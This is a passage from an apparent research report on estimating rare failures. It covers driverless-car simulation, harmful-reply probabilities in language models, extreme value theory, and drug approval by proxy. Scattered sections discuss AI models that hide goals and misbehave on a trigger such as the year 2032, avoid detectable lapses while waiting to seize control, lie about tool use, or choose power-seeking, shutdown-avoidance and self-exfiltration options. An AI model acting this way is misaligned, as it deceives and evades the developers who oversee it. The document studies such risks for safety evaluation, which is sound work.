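The Autoware result shows that the method can run on a complete driving system, but it is a poor demonstration of the method's power. Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, often enough that about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would give its crash rate to within 10 percent. The faults found along the way may be more useful. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

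"Without bias" also means only that the weights correct for the extra danger the researchers added. The result still depends on how accurately they modelled ordinary traffic, as in any simulation. Liu, Yan and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Making other drivers more dangerous would do little to uncover crashes like these, for the same reason that the tester in the earlier example missed the low sun.

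### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, so in principle these methods suit its rare failures well. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the first systematic comparison in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed tiny models with one, two or four layers random sequences of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the most likely to come next.

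None of these outputs was harmful, but Wu and Hilton could measure how common each one was by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to the computation needed for only about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would find, on average, less than one example of even the most common of these outputs.

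Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then reweight them. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the target token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

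This result was disappointing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, because its own ideas had inspired the extrapolation methods. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that the long-term aim is to deal with worst-case behaviour, including that of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. In a talk a year later, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) still thought methods that examine a model's internals were more promising. He gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never find an input that triggers this change, but a method that works from the model's internals might not need one.

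The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and data, and points out that the score Wu and Hilton used gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them.

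Parulekar and Liu added their own splitting method, which moves step by step through the model's internal activity. They compared it with the strongest extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better. The second score seems more relevant to catastrophic failures, since an overestimate wastes effort but an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The developer would still want to know how large the overestimate is, because a method that always reported a high risk would be useless.

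The splitting method can also reach patterns of internal activity that no actual text would produce. Even the "true" values are rough. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, which gives a relative error of about 48 percent.

### Harmful replies to the same question

Wu and Hilton varied the input and had the model always choose its most likely token. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. They asked each question once with the model always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness. Another AI model judged which replies were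 harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful reply when asked once | Questions with at least one in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid asking 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues made a less safe copy of each model by altering its internal activity. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each reply by the probability that the original would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. They also tuned how far the copy departed from the original, because a copy that is too similar writes few harmful replies, while one that is too different writes harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write.

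The estimates broadly matched those from plain sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, plain sampling of 500 replies would have a 95 percent chance of finding no harmful ones.

The evidence for the method's accuracy also covers only rates down to roughly one in 10,000. The researchers checked it against 10,000 plain replies, which would contain only one harmful reply on average at that rate. They excluded from the comparison every question for which none of the plain replies were harmful. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion, and the study doesn't show whether those are right.

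Small changes in wording mattered much more than sampling error. When another model reworded the questions without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Phi-4's estimated probability went from about one in a million to 19 percent. If one user in 1,000 used the second wording and everyone else used the first, the average risk would be about 200 times what the first wording suggests. Angell and colleagues therefore combine estimates for many questions to predict how high the probability will be for the worst questions still to come, using a kind of extrapolation that the next section covers.

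In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far it departed from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training.

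These events were much easier to check than real harm. In that family, for example, the researchers only had to check whether certain tokens appeared in the output, so they could establish the true probabilities independently. The estimates were also rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That could still be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

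Long outputs are harder, because the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the copy makes every token of a harmful text just 1 percent more likely than the original does, it makes a 1,000-token text about 21,000 times more likely. Small per-token differences between texts can therefore give them hugely different weights, and one or two texts may dominate the estimate. An AI agent may write many thousands of tokens during a task. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or seek power as motivation for their work, but they did not test the method on such agents.

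### Splitting a reply as the model writes it

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than an unsafe copy. They have it write many replies at once and pause it at intervals. At each pause they sort the unfinished replies into groups by how likely each seems to end in harm, then copy replies in thinly filled groups and drop some from crowded ones. The copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is right on average however they sort the replies.

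A poor way of sorting still makes individual estimates very unreliable. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued the opening of a story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. Its estimated probability, from plain sampling of about a million stories, was 1.24 in 100,000. The table shows how much estimates from 14,336 stories varied between runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues give the efficiency of their own methods, and the figure for the method of Angell and colleagues follows from the same formula.

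| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate (per 100,000) | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.9 | 1 |
| Sorting by the model's internal activity, then by toxicity | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Sorting by toxicity alone | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Sorting at random | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | 3.7 | 0.6 |

Only the first way of sorting beat plain sampling, by about a factor of two. Sorting by toxicity alone probably failed because the opening words of a story rarely reveal whether it will turn toxic. With random sorting, 91 percent of the runs returned zero. Even the best method had a standard deviation larger than the probability it was estimating, so a single run would show little more than that the event was rare. The result for the unsafe copy comes from one story opening, and a rival team ran the method, so it does not overturn Angell and colleagues'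 own results on larger models. It does show that an efficiency gain of 10 to 20 times on one task may disappear on another.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the true probability of failure from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. They then recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The estimates from the unsafe copy, which they had tuned to the old definition, were 58 percent too low. Those from their own method, when it sorted by internal activity first, were within about 2 percent of the true value. The unsafe copy had rarely produced the milder toxicity that the new definition included.

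### Testing a model from outside

Building an unsafe copy of a model requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The method turns lists of random numbers into prompts, using the vocabulary of a small separate model. Changing the numbers slightly changes the prompt slightly, so the method can use splitting, with steps of probability 0.1.

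They measured two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that endlessly repeat themselves. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave replies that long to about one prompt in 3,000. If the draws were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 17 percent, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to be as accurate. GPT-5.4 gave replies that long to 1.3 percent of prompts, but its reasoning-length setting was different, so the figures do not show which model is more prone to the fault.

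In four cases on open models, Eshra and colleagues repeated the procedure five times, and the average agreed with plain sampling. They make no claims about its accuracy for much rarer events.

The failure rate depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B model wrote overlong replies to 54.5 percent of prompts built from its own vocabulary but to only 0.9 percent of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure estimates how often users would encounter the fault, because users do not write prompts like these. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. When the researchers tested two newer models with the same two sources of prompts, the models ranked in the same order for each fault with both sources. But the worse model's rate of repetition was 1.2 times the better model's with one source and seven times with the other.

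### What the probability refers to

All of these methods estimate how often failure occurs, by one measure, under one distribution of inputs. The measure can be wrong even if the sampling is perfect. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. A model that never wrote anything harmful would then appear to have a failure probability of one in 10,000, and more samples would not correct the error. Measuring a risk of one in a billion would require a judge whose false alarms are rarer than that. Missing real harm is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model with bad aims could do harm in ways that a judge does not detect.

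An error in the distribution of inputs is easier to correct, provided the tester knows the right distribution. Importance sampling uses the real frequency of each scene only to weight its result, so a tester who later learns that wrong-way drivers are three times as common as expected can triple the weight of those scenes and recalculate without running any scene again.

Even when the frequencies of inputs in use are unknown, a limit on how far they differ from the test frequencies is useful. If no input is more than *R* times as common in use as in the test, the probability of failure in use is at most *R* times the probability in the test. If *R* is 1,000, a model that fails on one test input in a billion would fail on at most one in a million in use. Such small probabilities are therefore worth estimating even for a system that will answer far fewer than a billion queries.

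For catastrophic behaviour by an AI agent, nobody knows *R*. Hilton's example shows how large it could be. If one test input in a billion contained convincing evidence that the year was 2032, a model that always misbehaved on seeing such evidence would have a failure probability of one in a billion in the test but would fail every time in 2032. If the test inputs contained no such evidence, even a perfect estimate of the test failure probability would be zero. An agent's first real opportunity to seize control of something important raises the same difficulty, because nobody knows what such an opportunity would look like or how often one would arise.

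## Extrapolating from frequent mild events to rare severe ones

Importance sampling and splitting both require the tester to produce the failure itself, at least in simulation. A tester who cannot do this can instead measure milder events of the same kind and extrapolate. For example, two cars that cross the same spot half a second apart have nearly crashed, and this happens far more often than a crash. If gaps become rarer in a regular way as they get shorter, a tester who has measured enough short gaps can estimate how often the gap reaches zero and the cars crash.

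The estimate depends on three premises:

- Near misses and crashes come from one causal process. If most near misses involved impatient drivers and most crashes involved drivers who had fallen asleep, near misses would reveal little about crashes.
- The tail of the distribution, meaning its most extreme part, is stable. The pattern among the observed events has to continue beyond them, and it has to stay the same after the observation ends.
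- The measure of severity tracks harm. A half-second gap between two cars at walking pace is much less dangerous than the same gap at 50 mph.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, provides a curve for this extrapolation. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level.

To apply it to traffic, researchers choose a threshold, such as a gap of one second, and keep only the events beyond it. Let *y* be how far an event goes past the threshold, so that a gap of 0.7 seconds has a *y* of 0.3 and a crash has a *y* of 1. If the threshold is extreme enough, *y* approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary gaps looks like (with few exceptions):

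$$P(Y > y) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes how spread out the extreme events are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and each additional tenth of a second makes an event rarer by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the tail thins out more slowly than that. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at $y = \sigma/|\xi|$, the largest possible value of $y$.

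Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records 100 gaps of under a second in 80 hours of daylight, and that the best fit is σ = 0.25 and ξ = −0.2. The chance that an event past the threshold is a crash is then

$$\left(1 - 0.2\times\frac{1}{0.25}\right)^{5} = 0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

In a year's 4,000 hours of daylight, the intersection would have 5,000 such events and about 1.6 crashes. The researchers can calculate this without having seen a crash.

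The answer depends very strongly on the shape. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only ξ.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an event past the threshold is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 1.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 30 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 92 |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 173 |

With only 100 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08, so the data could not rule out either −0.3 or −0.1. In a real fit, a higher ξ comes with a lower σ, which narrows the range of estimated crashes somewhat, but it would still run from none at ξ = −0.3 to about 11 a year at ξ = −0.1.

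Researchers could get more data by choosing a milder threshold, such as three seconds. But the formula is only an approximation for extreme events, and it may not fit ordinary ones.

### Near misses and crashes

Older studies often estimated crashes from near misses using a fixed ratio, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that this ratio is hard to keep stable. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of extreme value theory in road safety to a 1996 report. Songchitruksa and Tarko presented the detailed method in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006).

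Songchitruksa and Tarko studied right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They observed each intersection for eight hours and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and a vehicle on a crossing path reaching it. At seven of the 12, the number of crashes estimated from these times fell within the confidence interval from past crash records. The estimates were imprecise because the observation period was short. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash records.

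Extrapolating from mild events to severe ones assumes that both arise from the same causal process, but this assumption can fail even at a single intersection. In their technical report *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko attribute some short gaps between vehicles to drivers who ran a red light or set off early. Others occurred because a queue had backed up into the intersection and cars were creeping across each other's paths. Leaving out the creeping cars could make a congested intersection look safe, but including them could exaggerate its risk. The researchers tried filtering out slow crossings at the sites where queues caused the most trouble.

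Yue and colleagues tested several newer versions of the method at three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, using 11 hours of video and three years of insurance records. Researchers usually choose the threshold by eye from graphs. Yue and colleagues instead estimated it by fitting one distribution to the ordinary near misses and a generalised Pareto distribution to the extreme ones. They tried five distributions for the ordinary near misses, including the three in the table. They also tried quantile regression, which varies the threshold with the traffic. All the figures are rear-end crashes per year.

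| | 72 Ave & 128 St | 72 Ave & 132 St | Fraser Hwy & 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crashes | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Estimated threshold, lognormal | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Estimated threshold, normal | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Estimated threshold, gamma | 13.2 | 2.7 | 130.5 |
| Threshold chosen from graphs | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| Quantile regression | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |

The lognormal version came very close to the recorded crashes, although its 95 percent interval for Fraser Highway ran from 0 to 37.9. It also had the best statistical fit of the five. But a better fit to the near misses did not always mean a better estimate of crashes. The gamma version fitted much better than the normal one, yet its estimate for Fraser Highway was about 35 times the normal version's and far less accurate. Quantile regression matched the observed near misses slightly more closely than the lognormal version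 did, but overestimated the crashes at Fraser Highway by a factor of 60. Without crash records, researchers could easily have chosen one of the inaccurate versions.

Cameras can record near misses only on existing roads, so researchers would have to simulate near misses to predict crashes on a road that hasn't been built. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried this at five existing intersections in Leeds, England, using a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. Their predictions fell within the 95 percent intervals from police records at all five intersections when they fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the hours before fitting.

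This was an easy test to pass. Each intersection had between one and eight crashes in three years, so the intervals were wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five. The simulated cars sometimes crashed too, at one intersection more than 47,000 times a year. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulation that is fairly realistic about mild events can therefore still be useless for severe ones.

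Near misses may be better at showing which roads are dangerous than at predicting how many crashes those roads will have. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto car software. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient linking the two was roughly ten times as large in Virginia. A formula from one state could therefore give badly wrong crash numbers in the other. Li and colleagues also cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: the two must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Of these, researchers have mostly checked the correlation.

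### Forecasting a chatbot's worst replies

An AI developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used extreme value theory to predict how models would behave across the larger number of queries.

The extrapolation starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. If one reply in 10,000 contains the instructions, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. The elicitation probability is more informative than that single reply because it measures how close the query came to producing the behaviour, much as a gap in seconds measures how close two cars came to crashing.

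Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the largest value to expect among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. To derive the formula, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the tail of the scores follows the generalised Pareto formula with ξ = 0. Fixing the shape avoids the large swings in the traffic example, but the forecasts will be wrong if the true shape is different.

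Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of queries has then shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its remaining size. The largest elicitation probability would be about $10^{-2.7}$ (one in 460) among 10,000 queries and about $10^{-1.8}$ (one in 60) among 100,000.

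The researchers tested the forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models in two settings. In the first, another model wrote queries asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance, rather than the total probability of all replies that would help. In the second, they wanted to know whether any of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions. The harmful options involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights or other important information to an outside location.

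They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a lognormal distribution to all the queries instead of concentrating on the most extreme ones. The table shows the average errors converted to factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error of Jones and colleagues' method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence for any query | 50 | 250 |
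| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 tested | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tested | 20 | 320 |
| Highest probability of a harmful choice, if none exceeded 50% in the test | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasts of the highest probability of the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. They were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 percent of the time, while the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time.

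In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would get such a reply more than half the time.

These results are good enough for a developer to forecast that a fault absent from 1,000 queries will probably appear among 100,000. Forecasts for billions of queries would be far outside the range that anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they lacked the resources to test it.

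The forecasts also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Real conversations, such as those OpenAI replays, could make the test more representative, but users may still ask a new model different things. Eshra and colleagues cite the forecasts without testing them, though their own results on overlong replies show how much the source of the queries can matter. Angell and colleagues later made forecasts with a similar extrapolation, from probabilities they estimated by importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested as a way to reduce the computation needed.

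### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who often had extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats usually did no harm themselves, and several drugs could suppress them. Many doctors expected that suppressing them would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began to test this in 1987 at 27 centres. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, patients first took the drugs openly so that doctors could find out who responded. Only the 1,727 people who responded, by the measure doctors had already been using, went on to the main part of the trial. Each was randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

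In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than those on placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but that part also ended early because of excess deaths.

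The extrapolation failed because it assumed that extra beats and deaths came from one causal process. In untreated patients, the two probably occurred together because a damaged heart caused both. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the heart, and they must also have killed some patients in another way, though *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the trial's final report, describes the mechanism as unknown. Once patients were taking the drugs, a low number of extra beats no longer indicated a low risk of death.

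More serious warning signs would not have revealed the problem either. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal episodes of a dangerously fast heartbeat were about equally common in both groups. Anyone extrapolating from these events would have predicted no difference in deaths, but the death rate on the drugs was more than twice as high.

### Do small lapses and catastrophic acts share a cause?

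AI models often commit small lapses, such as lying about whether they used a tool. If these lapses had the same cause as a deliberate attempt to seize control, developers could count them and extrapolate to estimate how likely such an attempt is.

For some kinds of harm, mild and severe events plausibly share a cause. If training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching convenient conclusions, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, the model would probably take minor shortcuts often and do something much worse occasionally. The shortcuts would then be a useful warning. A shared cause is even more likely when users ask for dangerous information, because a failed request and a successful one may differ only in their wording or in the randomness of the reply. Jones and colleagues tested this case most thoroughly.

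A model that was waiting for a chance to seize control would have a reason to avoid small lapses, since they could lead its developer to retrain it or take it out of use. It might therefore have fewer lapses than a careless model with no such aim. And if ordinary use never gave it a real opportunity, its record would contain no milder attempts to seize control from which to extrapolate.

Training could break the link between mild and severe events, as the heart drugs did. Developers train models not to repeat the lapses they find. This may make a model more honest in general, in which case severe misconduct should become rarer too. But it may only teach the model to avoid the lapses that developers can detect, leaving severe misconduct as likely as before. The count of detected lapses would fall in either case, so it isn't enough to tell which has happened.

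It is also unclear whether the available measures track harm. Jones and colleagues measured which option a model picked in a multiple-choice question about power, and they acknowledge that the model might behave differently in a more open-ended situation. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident show that a model's answers can differ greatly from its actions.

Frequent lapses are therefore a good reason to worry about a model, but an absence of lapses is weak evidence that it would turn down a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Doctors discovered they were wrong about extra heartbeats by randomising the treatment and counting the deaths. An AI developer could similarly train some copies of a model against small lapses and leave others alone, but it could not let either group cause catastrophes, so it would have to count something safer instead.

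## Animals, related diseases and harmless tasks as substitutes

Under its Animal Rule of 2002, the FDA can approve a drug based on evidence that it works in animals when nobody can test it in patients. The animals serve as a proxy, or safer substitute, for patients. The FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way, and researchers have since tried it in patients during outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. Evaluators also rely on proxies, usually exam questions and harmless laboratory work, to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

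### The Animal Rule

The FDA normally wants trials in patients before it accepts that a drug works. The final rule in the Federal Register (2002) lets it rely on animal studies instead if a human trial would be unethical and field trials are not feasible. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, the rule does not apply if the product could be approved on other evidence, such as a measurement in patients that stands in for survival (the kind that misled doctors in the heart-rhythm trial).

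The standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) is that the animal results make the product "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans". There are four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes disease and how the product prevents or reduces it.
- The product works in more than one species, or in a single species that researchers understand well enough to predict the human response.
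- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit that people need, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- The data are good enough to choose a dose that should work in people.

The company must still show that the drug is safe in humans, according to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*. Tecovirimat's main safety trial gave the drug to 359 of its 449 healthy volunteers. With 359 people taking the drug, a trial has about a 70 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

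The company must also study the product in patients once an emergency makes this feasible and ethical. The European Union set a similar condition when it authorised tecovirimat in January 2022. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026), the manufacturer must send yearly updates and, if smallpox breaks out, run a controlled trial.

Such a trial is hard to run during an emergency. After mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, American doctors prescribed tecovirimat to about 7,100 people through a special-access programme with no control group. More than 76 percent recovered without lasting effects, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the drug. Jason Zucker, who co-led a later trial, argues in CUIMC News' *An Antiviral Drug for Smallpox Didn’t Help Patients with Mpox. What’s Next?* that enrolling those patients in a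 trial would have produced an answer sooner.

### A smallpox drug tested without smallpox

*The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*, by Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues, describes why infecting monkeys with smallpox and treating some of them did not work as a test of the drug. In nature the virus infects only humans, and only two laboratories in the world may handle it. Monkeys that inhaled it rarely fell ill. A large injected dose killed fewer than half of the monkeys given it. A still larger dose killed them all, but the disease resembled rare forms of smallpox, without the typical rash. In small studies, monkeys treated with tecovirimat had fewer lesions and shed less virus, but there were too few animals to show whether the drug saved lives.

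In 2011 an FDA advisory committee agreed that companies could use related viruses instead. The case for this was fairly strong for tecovirimat. The drug blocks a protein that viruses of this family, the orthopoxviruses, use to leave one cell and spread to others. The protein differs little among orthopoxviruses, and in laboratory cultures tecovirimat stopped the smallpox virus itself from spreading.

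The evidence for approval came from four studies in monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and two in rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. The monkeys received a lethal dose of virus and developed a rash after about four days. EMA reports that 83 percent survived if treatment began on the fourth day and 50 percent if it began on the sixth, while none survived without treatment. Nearly all the rabbits treated from the fourth day survived, while every untreated rabbit became so ill that the researchers had to put it down.

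The FDA then needed a human dose, although nobody could measure how the body of a smallpox patient would handle the drug. Merchlinsky and colleagues explain how it bridged the gap:

1. Researchers compared drug levels in the blood of infected and healthy animals. The levels were about the same, so the FDA assumed that smallpox would not change them much in people either. Measurements from healthy volunteers could then stand in for measurements from patients.
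2. The FDA based the dose on monkeys because they needed higher drug levels than rabbits did.
3. A daily dose of 3 milligrams per kilogram was enough to improve the monkeys' survival, but 10 milligrams also did the most to reduce lesions and virus. The FDA used the higher figure.
4. Modelling suggested that 600 milligrams a day would give people similar levels. The FDA proposed 600 milligrams twice a day, because people absorb only about half as much of the drug on an empty stomach.

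The most important measurement was the lowest drug level between doses, since virus could escape from cells during even a brief dip. That level was four to eight times as high in the volunteers as in the monkeys on 10 milligrams.

By the time the FDA approved tecovirimat in July 2018, the government had stockpiled two million courses. The US label, which Medthority reproduces, states that nobody has determined whether the drug works against smallpox in humans.

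### Four trials in people with mpox

Mpox is the human disease caused by monkeypox virus, the virus the researchers had given to the monkeys. It typically causes fever and a painful rash, and most patients recover without treatment. The virus has two main types. Clade I circulates mainly in Central and East Africa and causes more severe disease, while clade II caused the worldwide outbreak of 2022.

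Four randomised trials compared two weeks of tecovirimat with a placebo. The STOMP figures come from *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from EMA. In the last column, a number above 1 means patients on tecovirimat healed faster.

| Trial | Virus | Patients randomised | Median days ill before treatment | Tecovirimat compared with placebo | Relative rate of healing (95% interval) |
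|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Clade I | 597 | 6 | Healed in 7 days vs 8 (median) | 1.13 (0.97–1.31) |
| STOMP | Clade II | 412 | 8 | 83% vs 84% healed by day 29 | 0.98 (0.74–1.31) |
| UNITY | Clade II | 480 | 9 | Healed in 17.5 days vs 17.6 (median) | 1.02 (0.92–1.12) |
| PLATINUM-UK | Clade II | 35 | 7 | Healed in 6 days vs 6 (median) | 0.93 (0.42–2.02) |

PALM007 took place at two hospitals in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its patients had a median age of 11, and 65 percent had more than 100 lesions. The main outcome was the number of days until every skin lesion had scabbed over, peeled or healed. *Detailed results from PALM007 study* (Collins) reports that three of the 295 patients on tecovirimat and four of the 302 on placebo died within 28 days. With so few deaths, the trial would probably not have shown whether the drug cut mortality by 80 percent or tripled it.

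STOMP enrolled adults in seven countries and used a similar outcome, except that lesions in places such as the mouth had to heal completely. Of the 412 people randomised, 336 had confirmed mpox with active lesions and were included in the main analysis. Among patients with severe pain, scores on an 11-point scale fell by 3.2 points with tecovirimat and 3.1 with placebo. The drug may have cleared the virus slightly sooner. *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025), from NIAID, the US institute that funded the trial, reports that 48 percent of treated patients had no detectable virus in their lesions on day eight, compared with 37 percent on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and had almost disappeared a week later. The organisers stopped enrolment in late 2024 because an interim analysis showed no benefit.

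Healing times were longer in UNITY because patients counted as healed only once new skin covered every lesion. Ten patients on tecovirimat developed complications, compared with 18 on placebo, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. PLATINUM-UK recruited only 35 of the planned 500 people, so it adds very little evidence.

The trials do not rule out a small benefit. The results of PALM007 and STOMP are each compatible with a healing rate up to 31 percent higher on tecovirimat, and those of UNITY with a rate up to 12 percent higher. Even the largest of these benefits would be far smaller than the monkey results suggested.

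### What the mpox trials show about smallpox

Neither the monkeys nor the mpox patients were much like a person with smallpox.

| | Monkeys in the approval studies | Mpox patients in the trials | Smallpox patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Macaque | Human | Human |
| Virus | Monkeypox | Monkeypox | Smallpox |
| Source of infection | Injection into the blood | Contact with people or animals | Contact with people, or an attack |
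| Start of treatment | Mostly 4 days after infection | Typically 6 to 9 days after first symptoms | Unknown |
| Deaths without treatment | All | Under 2% in PALM007 | About a third |
| Main outcome | Survival | Healing | Survival |

The patients were better substitutes in species and in the natural course of infection, while the monkeys were better in severity and in the outcome that matters most. Which result to trust depends on why the drug failed in the patients.

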